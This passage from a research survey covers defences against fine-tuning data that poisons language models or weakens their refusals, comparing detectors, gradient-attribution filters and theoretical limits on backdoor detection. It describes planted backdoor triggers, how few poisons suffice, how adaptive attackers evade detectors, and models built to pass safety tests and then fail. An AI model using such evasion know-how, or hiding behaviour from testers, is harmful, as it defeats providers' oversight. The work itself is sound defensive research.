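*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) studies poison that is closer to the harmless-looking data in fine-tuning experiments. Each poisoned example pairs an ordinary description of a programming task with code that works but has a security flaw. The examples contain no trigger, and their descriptions are the same as those for clean examples. Improta trained three models on about 1,200 examples and compared spectral signatures and activation clustering with static analysis, which searches the code itself for known insecure patterns.

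The table shows results for static analysis and for spectral signatures on CodeT5+, the model on which spectral signatures worked best. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and F1 combines precision and recall into one score between 0 and 1.

| Method | Poison in the dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 5% | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
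| Spectral signatures | 20% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Static analysis | 5% | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Static analysis | 20% | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Activation clustering did little better than spectral signatures. Its best F1 score on any model was 0.40, with 20% of the data poisoned. Improta found that it either missed many poisoned examples or threw out large amounts of clean data. On a dataset with no poison, one version of the method flagged 61% of the examples and another flagged 1%. A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned has no good way to choose between the two versions.

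Static analysis did best because the flaws were visible in the code. Harmless data that weakens refusal has no such flaw for a content check to find, so a provider would have only the weaker methods. However, Improta's three models are small, and two of them have about 220 million weights. The model that was worst at writing code also gave the worst detection results, so a stronger model's representations might separate the poison better.

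### A few poisons in a large dataset

Spectral signatures depend on the share of the data that is poisoned, but an attack's success may depend more on the number of poisoned examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, trained models to summarize code and planted triggers meant to make them give a fixed, false summary. One poisoned example among 10,000 had no effect, but 20 among 200,000, the same share, planted a working backdoor in two models with all three kinds of trigger. With 20 poisoned examples among 300,000, the simplest trigger worked 82.9% of the time on one model.

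Spectral signatures found none of those 20 poisons. They also found none of 8 poisons among 10,000 examples, although the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in one of the models. This was a hard test, because the defender removed only 1.5 times as many examples as there were poisons, or 30 in the first case and 12 in the second. A defender who removed more might have caught some. Activation clustering also does badly when poison is rare. According to Wang, Yang and colleagues, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) found that activation clustering caught less than 1.24% of the poisons when they made up 0.5% of the data.

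The condition that Tran and colleagues proved helps explain this. If the number of poisons stays fixed while the dataset grows, *ε* shrinks and the required distance grows with the square root of the dataset's size. For 20 poisons, that distance is about 11*σ* in a dataset of 400 examples, 24*σ* in one of 2,000 and 300*σ* in one of 300,000. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can still succeed at smaller distances. But a few poisons add so little to the total variance that the main direction probably reflects something else. In activation clustering, 20 examples among 300,000 also have almost no effect on where k-means places its two centers.

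Larger language models may have the same weakness, judging by the finding in the title of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025). A defender who assumes that an attacker needs 1% of the data would then set the detection threshold for the wrong poisoning rate. As the dataset grows, the defender needs a more accurate detector or has to discard more clean data to catch the same number of poisoned samples.

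The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs is not exactly constant. When Wang, Yang and colleagues put 20 poisons into the full set of 454,451 examples, no trigger worked more than 14.1% of the time. Larger batches also weakened the attack considerably. These results concern backdoors. The harmless requests that Wang, Hu and colleagues rewrote did little damage to refusal when they made up only 10% of a dataset, so for some kinds of harmless-looking data, the number needed may grow with the dataset.

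### Comparing the data with known refusals

Comparing each example with a fixed reference is one way to avoid relying on a clean majority. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents LARF, a two-stage method meant to filter harmless-looking data that weakens refusal. Its reference examples are harmful requests with either compliant or refusing answers.

In the first stage, the researchers find the layer that most influences refusal. They scale each layer's weights up and down by 10% or 20% and count how many harmless but suspicious-sounding requests the model refuses. They pick the layer where scaling changes this count most, which was the 13th in two Llama models and the 18th in Qwen2.5.

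The second stage averages the representations of the compliant answers at that layer to get *r*₍unsafe₎, and those of the refusals to get *r*₍safe₎. An example with representation *r* then scores

$$\cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}})-\cos(r, r_{\text{safe}}).$$

A high score means that the example lies closer to harmful compliance than to refusal. Ten dangerous examples would all score high even if the dataset contained nothing else, whereas spectral signatures would give all ten a score of zero. The score also distinguishes unusually safe examples from unusually dangerous ones, which a squared projection cannot do.

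To test the scores, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples from Alpaca or Dolly. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and includes He and colleagues' gradient method for comparison.

| Model | Dataset | Before training | Random examples | Gradient method | LARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | 9.5% | 15.0% | 35.0% | 35.5% |
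| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 3.5% | 18.5% | 12.5% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 3.5% | 51.0% | 50.5% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 6.0% | 11.0% | 24.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dolly | 6.0% | 36.0% | 60.5% | 86.5% |

LARF found damaging examples in every case, and more reliably than the gradient method. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF rated safest lowered its attack success rate to 0%. Scoring examples only by their closeness to harmful answers worked less well. He and colleagues found the same when they left refusals out of their comparison. LARF also needs little compute, since scoring Alpaca with Llama-3.1-8B took half an hour and 18.4 gigabytes of graphics memory.

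However, finding the most damaging examples is easier than making a dataset safe. Li and colleagues also used LARF to filter datasets for programming, medical questions and math. In eight comparisons on DirectHarm4, another set of harmful requests, LARF lowered the attack success rate by 0 to 6 percentage points relative to random selection, or about 3 on average. Accuracy on the tasks hardly changed. After training on programming data, Qwen2.5's attack success rate was 31.5% with LARF and 37.5% with random selection. The original model's rate on the same requests was 9.25% in the selection experiments, so much of the damage apparently came from examples the filter left in.

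Zhang and colleagues' *DataShield*, which scores examples along a compliance direction, likewise picked out Alpaca examples that made Llama-3.1-8B safer. Both methods were designed around refusal, and their scores don't directly measure other hidden effects, such as a preference for owls or a tendency to be dishonest.

Other successors keep the original aim of finding backdoors. SPECTRE, which Tamang describes, estimates the normal variation of clean data using a method that poisoned examples distort less, and it outperformed ordinary spectral signatures against several backdoor attacks. Tamang's own method combines the scores of spectral signatures and activation clustering, but it also failed in the CIFAR-10 test where both of them failed. Wang, Yang and colleagues describe several defenses for code models that hide parts of an input and check for a sudden change in the output. These defenses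 depend on hiding a trigger, and harmless data that weakens refusal doesn't contain one.

### Harmless data that weakens refusal

None of these experiments tested spectral signatures or activation clustering on harmless data that weakens refusal. Li and colleagues compared LARF with random selection and three other methods, but not with these two. A provider can therefore infer very little about this kind of data from the near-perfect 2018 results. If either method finds nothing unusual in a customer's dataset, that is not evidence that the dataset is safe to train on.

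Both methods are likely to perform poorly on benign-looking data. Examples in ordinary instruction data weaken or strengthen refusal by degrees, so they don't divide into a clean group and a poisoned group. The main direction of variation in such data is probably topic, length or format. Since lists and math problems can weaken refusal, spectral signatures might catch a few damaging lists in a dataset of ordinary prose. In a dataset made up entirely of math problems, there would be no other kind of example for the problems to stand out from.

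Either method might make fine-tuning more harmful by removing refusals from the data. A few polite refusals in a customer's data could form a small, distinct cluster or lie far out along the main direction, so a defender who removed everything unusual would remove them. These could be the most useful examples in the dataset, since even a few refusals reduced the harm from Guan and colleagues' outliers.

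Spectral signatures and activation clustering are most likely to work when a third party slips a small group of unusual examples into someone else's data, as in the 1% experiment of Guan and colleagues. But Guan and colleagues chose their outliers by influence on the model's weights, and those examples may look ordinary in the model's representations. Damaging examples can also form a tight cluster, like the similar list questions described earlier, but the cluster is easy to find only if it is a small part of the data.

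Researchers could settle much of this with the experiment that Li and colleagues used for LARF. They would score Alpaca or Dolly with spectral signatures, fine-tune a model on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, and check whether it loses more refusals than a model fine-tuned on random examples. For activation clustering, they could train one model on each cluster. If the flagged examples did no more damage than random ones, the methods would not help with this problem, even when no attacker was trying to evade them.

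## Tests of influence functions and gradient attribution

Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for examples that differ from the rest of a dataset. Attribution methods instead estimate how much each training example contributes to a particular behavior, such as answering harmful requests. Like LARF, they don't need most of the data to be clean, and in principle they can flag an example that looks ordinary in every other way. The classical attribution method is the influence function, which comes from statistics.

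### What an influence function estimates

Testing 10,000 examples by retraining the model without each one would take 10,000 training runs. An influence function replaces the retraining with a calculation on one trained model.

Suppose training has found the weights *θ*\* that minimize the average loss *L*, and give one example *z* a small extra weight *ε*. At the new minimum the total gradient is zero again:

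$$\nabla L(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)=0.$$

Near *θ*\*, the gradient of *L* is roughly *H*(*θ* − *θ*\*), where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Solving for the shift in the weights gives −*εH*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*;*θ*\*). If *φ* measures the behavior, for example the probability of a compliant answer to a harmful request, then its rate of change with *ε* is

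$$I(z)=-\nabla\phi(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*).$$

A positive value means that more weight on *z* strengthens the behavior, so removing *z* should weaken it.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how much the rest of the training data would counteract a change to each weight. Suppose a model has two weights, and raising either one strengthens the behavior equally, but the training loss has a curvature of 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second. One example pushes the weights by (10, 1) and another by (1, 5). Without the Hessian, the first example scores 11 and the second scores 6. Dividing each push by the curvature changes the scores to 1.1 and 5.01, which reverses the order, because the other examples would undo most of a change to the first weight.

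Influence functions require inverting the Hessian, which has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 8 billion weights. Storing it at two bytes per entry would take 128 million terabytes. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, which is not true of large language models.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) traced misalignment to training data using EK-FAC, which approximates curvature with less computation. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds the layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix has about 280 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 34 million in total.

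Influence functions are slow even with the EK-FAC approximation. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples this way, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. At that rate, scoring a million examples would take more than 13 days on the same hardware. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, reports that another approximation, DataInf, is much faster than EK-FAC.

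The method that takes the least compute leaves out the Hessian and uses the dot product of two gradients, which also describes the effect of a single training step. Cosine similarity can be used instead to keep long gradients from dominating. Leaving out the Hessian may reduce accuracy only a little. On three datasets of bad advice, Paulo and colleagues found EK-FAC only slightly better than cosine similarity at picking out the examples that mattered, so they used cosine similarity for most of the other models they tested.

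### Adding a safe anchor

A gradient score needs something to compare each example with. He and colleagues averaged the gradients of a few harmful requests with compliant answers to get a harmful anchor, and the gradients of the same requests with refusals to get a safe anchor. Each example then scores

$$s(z)=g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}}-g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}=g(z)\cdot(g_{\text{harm}}-g_{\text{safe}}),$$

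where *g*(*z*) is the example's gradient. Anything the two anchors have in common cancels out.

Suppose the harmful anchor is (1, 0.5) and the safe anchor is (−1, 0.5). The first number separates compliance from refusal. The second is the same in both anchors and might reflect the subject or language of the requests. Two examples with gradients (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.1, 1.2) have the same dot product with the harmful anchor, since 0.3 + 0.2 and −0.1 + 0.6 both equal 0.5, so they get the same score if only that anchor is used. Their dot products with the safe anchor are −0.1 and 0.7. Subtracting these from 0.5 gives scores of 0.6 and −0.2, and only the first example looks dangerous.

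The same problem occurs in real datasets, both Alpaca and Dolly. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples using only the harmful anchor, fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-ranked examples led to an attack success rate of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% for the 100 highest-ranked.

Paulo and colleagues get a similar contrast from the model's own answers. They sample ten answers to each question, have a judge model score them, and weight each answer's gradient by how far its score is from the average for that question. Features that all the answers share, such as being in English or giving advice, mostly cancel out.

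Harmful reference texts also contain many harmless words. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (ICML 2026) treats the neutral words and ordinary facts in an unsafe text as noise and reduces their effect on the representations before comparing them. This significantly improved attribution for filtering jailbreaks and detecting gender bias, and outperformed methods based mainly on moderation classifiers. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes weight gradients as noisy and computationally demanding, and uses representations and their gradients instead. The denoising tests involved finding text with unsafe content, so they are only indirect evidence about data that looks harmless to a reader.

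### Scoring a million examples

Reddy and colleagues made gradient comparison fast enough for a whole post-training dataset. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, reduces the gradient of each layer to a 32-by-32 matrix by random projection, which roughly preserves dot products. It then approximates that matrix by the product of two vectors, *u* and *v*, so that each layer needs 64 stored numbers instead of 1,024. The similarity of two examples in a layer is

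$$(u\cdot u')\,(v\cdot v'),$$

which equals the dot product of the two approximated gradients. The method ignores curvature, since a filter only has to rank the examples.

SimpleLoRIF saves most of its time by computing gradients only in the last four blocks of the network. In a test with math problems, this cut the running time by 91.5%, and the scores predicted which questions a model would newly get right after training with an AUC of 0.684. Using two blocks reduced the AUC to 0.65, and using six or eight gained little over four. With a small Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters, SimpleLoRIF processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3 in 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs.

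Reddy and colleagues first tested whether gradients could link insecure code to the broad misalignment it causes. They used 6,000 insecure code examples, 6,000 closely matched secure ones, and two models that others had fine-tuned on the insecure set. They collected each model's misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, then scored every code example by its similarity to those answers.

| Model | AUC before insecure-code training | AUC after |
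|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The result for the fine-tuned Mistral model is impressive, because the code and the misaligned answers have nothing obvious in common. The Qwen result is only a little better than guessing. In both models, the signal was weak or absent before fine-tuning, which is when a provider would want to screen the data. So in this experiment, gradients were more useful for investigating a misaligned model than for preventing the misalignment.

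The results also depended on the reference answers. When the fine-tuned Qwen model scored the code against Mistral's misaligned answers, the AUC fell to 0.247, meaning the model usually ranked the secure code as more suspect. Scoring with Mistral against Qwen's misaligned answers worked nearly as well as before, with an AUC of 0.832.

### Filtering a real dataset

In a more practical test, Reddy and colleagues created SafeTulu by removing from Tulu 3 the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. To measure the match, they grouped the unsafe answers into clusters and compared each training example with the nearest cluster. They then trained four models on the remaining data, three times each.

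The table measures safety by the average success rate of GCG, an attack that adds a string of characters, optimized for each harmful request, to make the model comply. The judge is a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters that rated how unsafe each example's content was. The two-anchor filter is the gradient method of He and colleagues. Each filter removed 20% of the data.

| Model | All data | Random removal | Judge | Two-anchor filter | SafeTulu |
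|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative and refers to the three smaller models. The 22% comes from Qwen, where the drop was 10.7 percentage points. SafeTulu had the lowest rate for every model, and the differences for Qwen and the smaller Llama are well beyond the variation between runs. SafeTulu also did best against ActorBreaker, an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns, but the drop was smaller, at 3 to 7 points, and the attack still succeeded 36% to 43% of the time.

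Filtering improved safety without making the models less useful. Scores for math, programming, medical questions and general knowledge mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. The larger Llama model scored 67.5% on GSM8K, compared with 68.5% without filtering, and refused slightly fewer harmless requests. Some of the apparent gains in usefulness are probably noise. Qwen's score for following instructions rose from 37.2% to 46.1%, but removing random examples raised it to 45.2%.

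The comparison with the judge is less decisive than it looks. The judge gave whole-number scores from 0 to 5, and the researchers broke ties at random. This method removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven varied subsets, including math, code, tables and science. Such uniform rates suggest that nearly everything in those subsets had the same score and that random choice filled much of the 20% quota. With the smaller Llama model, the judge worked best when it removed 10% of the data, giving an attack success rate of 35.0%. That is still worse than SafeTulu's 30.3%, but the gap is about half as large.

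The two-anchor filter may also have been at a disadvantage because Reddy and colleagues built its anchors by averaging over a broad range of harms. He and colleagues used ten examples of a single kind because they suspected that variety made the average noisier. SafeTulu's clusters avoid that problem, which could explain part of its advantage.

#### What the filter removed

SafeTulu has no safe anchor, so it may have discarded useful safety training data. The filter removed 39.4% and 41.0% of two subsets that deal with harmful requests, about twice its overall rate. One removed example is a plain refusal of an illegal request. A score based only on unsafe answers can count a refusal as dangerous if it is similar enough to an unsafe answer on the same subject.

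Much of the removed data was unrelated to harm. Within a subset of math solutions that use Python, the filter removed examples with error messages from failed code at 1.71 times the subset's usual rate. It also removed a disproportionate share of requests to write a simple Python function and of math problems told as short stories. It kept more of the problems that involve algebra or differential equations. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct answers may reinforce a general habit of immediate compliance, but the removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of eleven major subsets. They present these patterns as suggestive because they did not retrain a model without each type of data to test its effect.

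The study compares models fine-tuned on filtered and unfiltered data but doesn't report their attack success rates before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what share of the safety loss filtering prevented. The study also used only one set of unsafe answers as a reference and didn't test for specific problems such as flattery.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a loss of refusal that arose in real training and was not planted by researchers. The open model OLMo 2 7B learned during preference training to comply with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused. The researchers traced this change to particular examples using a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Filtering out those examples and retraining significantly reduced the harmful compliance.

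### Removing planted examples

Gradient filters have done much better when researchers planted the bad examples themselves. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, replace the reference answers with a measure of refusal. For a harmful request, they take the model's score for a word that typically opens a refusal and subtract its score for a word that typically opens a compliant answer. Call this difference *S*. An example is suspect if

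$$\nabla\ell(z;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla S(\theta_0)$$

is large, where *θ*₀ stands for the weights before fine-tuning. A training step moves the weights against the first gradient, so a large positive value means that the step makes refusal less likely. Hu, Huang and colleagues prove that, for small steps, an average of this product over the course of training approximates the change in safety from leaving the example out. In practice they compute it once, at the start, with a single harmful request.

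The most relevant test used a mixture of 1,000 ordinary dialogue summaries and 100 "identity-shift" examples, which contain no harmful content but train a model to act as an obedient assistant. The table gives the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on this mixture, averaged over five runs.

| Defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Filtering with Llama Guard | 53% |
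| Filtering with OpenAI's moderation service | 29% |
| Adding safety examples | 8% |
| Gradient filter | 1% |

The gradient filter did not lower the model's score for summaries. When the planted examples were openly harmful instead, the filter reduced the rate from 98% to 1%, and Llama Guard reduced it to 7%. Scoring a dataset took about as long as one training pass, which adds about 25% to the time for a typical four-pass job.

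This problem was easier than SafeTulu's because the planted examples generally had higher gradient scores than ordinary data, so a cutoff between the two groups could remove most of the damage. Ordinary instruction data may contain no such gap. The safety-example defense, which adds refusals and requires no gradient calculations, provided most of the same benefit in this test. But it barely worked against the openly harmful examples, leaving the rate at 93%.

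The gradient filter also worked fairly well when bad examples outnumbered good ones. When 70% of the dataset was openly harmful, the attack success rate was 45% after one round of filtering and 0% after two. When 90% was harmful, the rate was still 25% after two rounds. The method relies on a safety test of the finished model to decide whether to filter again, so Hu, Huang and colleagues exclude backdoors and coded text, which such a test can miss.

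### When every example does some harm

Removing the worst examples helps less if the others also contribute to misalignment. Paulo and colleagues studied a dataset of 5,900 career questions, each paired with bad advice. Training on it raised OLMo 3 7B's rate of misaligned answers from less than 5% to more than 40% on questions about everyday problems, safety and the model's opinions about the world. The researchers trained the model 12 times on each filtered dataset, varying the starting point and the order of the data.

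| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| 20% at random | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |

Removing data from the top of the ranking had the opposite effect of removing the same amount from the bottom, so the scores are informative. But a filter that discards a fifth of the dataset to lower misalignment by 5 points is a poor defense. Training only on low-influence examples still produced a misaligned model, so a low score doesn't mean an example is safe.

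The ranking was informative throughout. The researchers divided the examples into ten equal groups by influence score and trained a model on each. The highest-scoring group produced about 20 points more misalignment than random examples did, and the lowest-scoring group produced about 20 points less.

Another experiment shows why classification accuracy is a poor guide to a filter's usefulness. Paulo and colleagues mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice. The safety classifier WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998), and better than EK-FAC did (0.9171). Yet removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left the model slightly less misaligned than removing WildGuard's top 20%. EK-FAC removed fewer pieces of bad advice, but the ones it removed contributed more to misalignment. This is encouraging for benign-looking data, because a filter can estimate an example's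 effect without detecting anything wrong in it.

The researchers could not explain what made an example influential. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to have higher influence scores, but choosing examples by those qualities worked less well than choosing them by influence.

Influence scores also depended on the model. Two runs of the same model ranked the examples similarly, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for automotive advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering generally worked best with scores from the model being trained. SafeTulu, however, used scores from a small Qwen model to protect larger models from other families. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a general loss of safety transfers between models more easily than the indirect connection between a narrow dataset and broad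 misalignment. A provider that trains its own model can avoid the issue by computing the scores on that model.

### Tracing a direction instead of an answer

A reference answer can lead an influence function to the wrong training examples. Kowal and colleagues asked a misaligned model about revenge, and its violent answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. Their alternative, Concept Influence, identifies training examples that strengthen a chosen direction in the model's activations, such as one associated with being "evil". For the same answer, it picked out training data about crime, oppression and conspiracy theories.

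Kowal and colleagues then simplify the calculation, first dropping the Hessian, then ignoring how the weights connect the activations of different inputs, and finally replacing gradients with activations. In the table, *a*(*x*,*y*) is the activation for a training request and its answer, and *y′* is the answer the model would have given on its own.

| Method | Score | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
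| Concept Influence | ∇(*v*·*a*)ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇ℓ | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | *v*·[*a*(*x*,*y*) − *a*(*x*,*y′*)] | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | *v*·*a*(*x*,*y*) | 57 seconds |

The vector filter is about 20 times faster than Concept Influence, but it does not account for what the model already does. An example that lies far along *v* gets a high score even if the model would have written the same answer and so would learn little from it.

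The tests used four datasets, each half ordinary and half flawed. In the main experiments, with Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence was the best filter on all four. The faster methods did well when the flawed data was close to the test questions, as with bad medical advice. When the flaws were mistakes in math solutions, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely. It could fail in the same way on harmless-looking data, where the connection between a training example and a harmful request is also remote. However, the compliance direction in *DataShield* is a similar shortcut, and it worked on Alpaca.

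On real data, the vector filter did best and used the least compute. Training Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-written conversations, raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. The harm was small even with the full dataset. Because 2% to 3% of the data was toxic, a content filter might also have helped.

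### Using the scores to screen data

All these methods need a reference for the kind of harm to look for, such as a set of unsafe answers, a measure of refusal or a direction in the model. Such a reference is easy to make for lost refusals, but for an unexpected side effect, such as the dishonesty that Anthropic traced to business data, a provider would have to suspect the problem first. In such cases, attribution is more useful after someone has noticed the behavior. For example, in a retraining test in *DATE-LM*, removing the 30 examples that a gradient method ranked as most unsafe improved safety more than removing the 30 that WildGuard selected, although only in one of the benchmark's settings.

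The scores also rank examples better than they classify them. Suppose again that a dataset has 100 bad examples among 10,000, and that a threshold wrongly flags 495 good ones. If the scores of good and bad examples follow bell curves of the same width, the threshold would catch about 47 of the bad examples with the Mistral model's AUC of 0.865, and about 10 with the Qwen model's AUC of 0.604. A provider could not fairly accuse a customer because of such a flag, although it might still decide to leave the example out.

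Leaving out many examples has its own cost. SafeTulu discards about 188,000 of them, most of which probably do no harm. Tulu 3 can spare them, but a company with 1,000 examples of its own writing style may not be able to lose 200. For the smaller Llama model, the best amount to remove was also hard to predict:

| Share of Tulu 3 removed | Attack success rate, gradient filter |
|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% |
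| 5% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 39.0% |

At a cutoff of 40%, the benefit was gone, perhaps because the filter had started removing data that supports refusal. Reddy and colleagues had to train and test a model at each cutoff to find the best one. Hu, Huang and colleagues automate a similar search for each customer's dataset, so the result is only as reliable as the safety test that determines when the search stops.

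## What happens when the attacker knows the detector

Most of the tests so far used data that was not designed to evade a detector. An adaptive attacker knows which detector the provider uses and prepares data to evade it. Reading a published paper about the method helps a little, but testing successive drafts of the dataset on a copy of the detector helps far more. The attacker may be a dishonest customer or an outside poisoner, and evasion can be harder for one than for the other.

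### Why every detector depends on an assumption

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can detect backdoors in general, only backdoors of some assumed kind. Their argument concerns image classifiers and has five steps:

1. A backdoor works if adding a trigger to a picture reliably changes the prediction, while predictions for other pictures stay about the same.
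2. Some natural features already fit this description. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and antlers make a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to answer "deer". Nobody planted these features.
3. An attacker can plant a feature that is just as plausible. Khaddaj and colleagues added hats to pictures of cats and left the labels correct. A hat on any other picture then pushed the classifier toward "cat".
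4. An honest person could have collected similar pictures of cats in hats. If the two datasets are the same, a detector that examines only the data gives the same verdict on both, so one verdict is wrong.
5. A working detector therefore needs an assumption about clean data or about attacks, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

The fourth step follows by logic alone, but the second and third rest on examples. The hat example shows that one plausible trigger exists, not that every useful attack can look natural.

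Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a formal version. Let *P*₀ be the distribution of clean examples, *P*_b that of poisoned ones, *N* the size of the training set and *γ* the poisoned share. The total variation distance, TV, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a dataset is equally likely to be clean or poisoned, then any detector's chance of error is at least

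$$\frac12-\frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_b).$$

With 20 poisoned examples and a distance of 0.01 between the two distributions, the detector is wrong at least 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This holds even if the defender knows both distributions exactly.

A real defender doesn't know the attacker's distribution, and the main theorem covers that case. If the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector has some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing, even if clean and poisoned examples hardly overlap. If the number is finite, the training set has to grow roughly with the square root of that number. There are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. With an allowed overlap of 1% and an allowed error rate of 5%, the formula requires about 10²⁴⁹ training examples.

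The theorem rules out only a detector that works against every attack, and Pichler and colleagues note that detection can succeed in specific scenarios. Their definition also doesn't require the poisoned data to have any effect on the model. A provider cares only about data that does damage, and it can try to measure that damage.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a related game in which the defender tries to spot the trigger when someone uses it. It shows that the defender can win if the models are simple enough. Under a cryptographic assumption, though, no efficient defense exists for general circuits of realistic size.

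### An assumption that is costly to violate

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues look for one that an attacker can't violate without weakening the attack. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average score on examples with a given feature when exactly *k* training examples contain it. The feature's strength is

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k).$$

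A successful backdoor must raise *g* from a low value with no poison to a high value with all of it, so *s* must be large somewhere in between. If 100 poisons raise the score from 10% to 90%, each adds 0.8 percentage points on average. The attacker can lower that average only by accepting a weaker backdoor or using more poisons.

In eight experiments on CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues removed the examples that scored highest on an estimate of this strength and retrained the classifier. The retrained classifier's accuracy on pictures with the trigger was within 1 percentage point of its accuracy on ordinary pictures. In the first experiment, accuracy on pictures with the trigger was 85% with this defense, 31% with spectral signatures, and 20% with either activation clustering or no defense.

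In one experiment, the assumption failed at first because half of the poison was already enough to plant the backdoor fully, so further examples added nothing. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by measuring strength on smaller samples of the data, but they had to notice the problem first. The method also required training 100,000 small classifiers for each experiment, which is infeasible for a large language model. Influence functions and gradient attribution estimate a similar quantity with less computation, and they also have the advantage that a low score should usually mean a small effect.

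### Does the argument apply to a general loss of refusal?

The argument applies to the data but much less to the trained model. Ordinary Alpaca examples can weaken refusal even when nobody intends it, just as a tennis ball can act as a trigger that nobody planted. A provider that examines only the dataset therefore can't always tell an attacker from an honest customer who chose similar data.

The provider may not need to tell them apart. Khaddaj and colleagues consider a hidden trigger, which a defender can't test without knowing what it is. A general loss of refusal appears without a trigger, in response to ordinary harmful requests that the provider can send to the model before releasing it. If the original model answers 2% of 330 harmful requests and the fine-tuned one answers 10%, the provider would expect about 7 answers from the first and 33 from the second, a difference too large to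 attribute to the choice of requests. To pass this test, an attacker has to accept a much smaller loss of refusal or make the loss conditional.

Fine-tuning might remove a model's refusals only for requests that contain a trigger or are written in a code, and an ordinary safety test would miss this. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) found that several attacked models seemed relatively safe on a standard test, and that the harm became clear only when testers phrased their requests as the attacker would. Accidental losses can also be uneven. Hawkins and colleagues found one in Portuguese but not in English, so even an honest customer's model needs more than one kind of test.

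*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) proved that no amount of questioning before fine-tuning can guarantee how a model will behave afterward, because models with different weights can give identical answers but respond differently to training. For example, a model that multiplies its input by two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, gives the same output for every input whether the weights are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). But one small training step changes the output in proportion to *w*₁² + *w*₂², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second.

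Bakman and colleagues also built language models that passed safety tests and then answered harmful requests after a single training step on harmless data. They trained the models to do this, so the experiment doesn't show that such extreme fragility arises naturally. Even if the original model scores well on safety, a provider still needs to test it again after each fine-tuning job.

### What each detector depends on

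| Detector | What it depends on | Can an attacker violate this? | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
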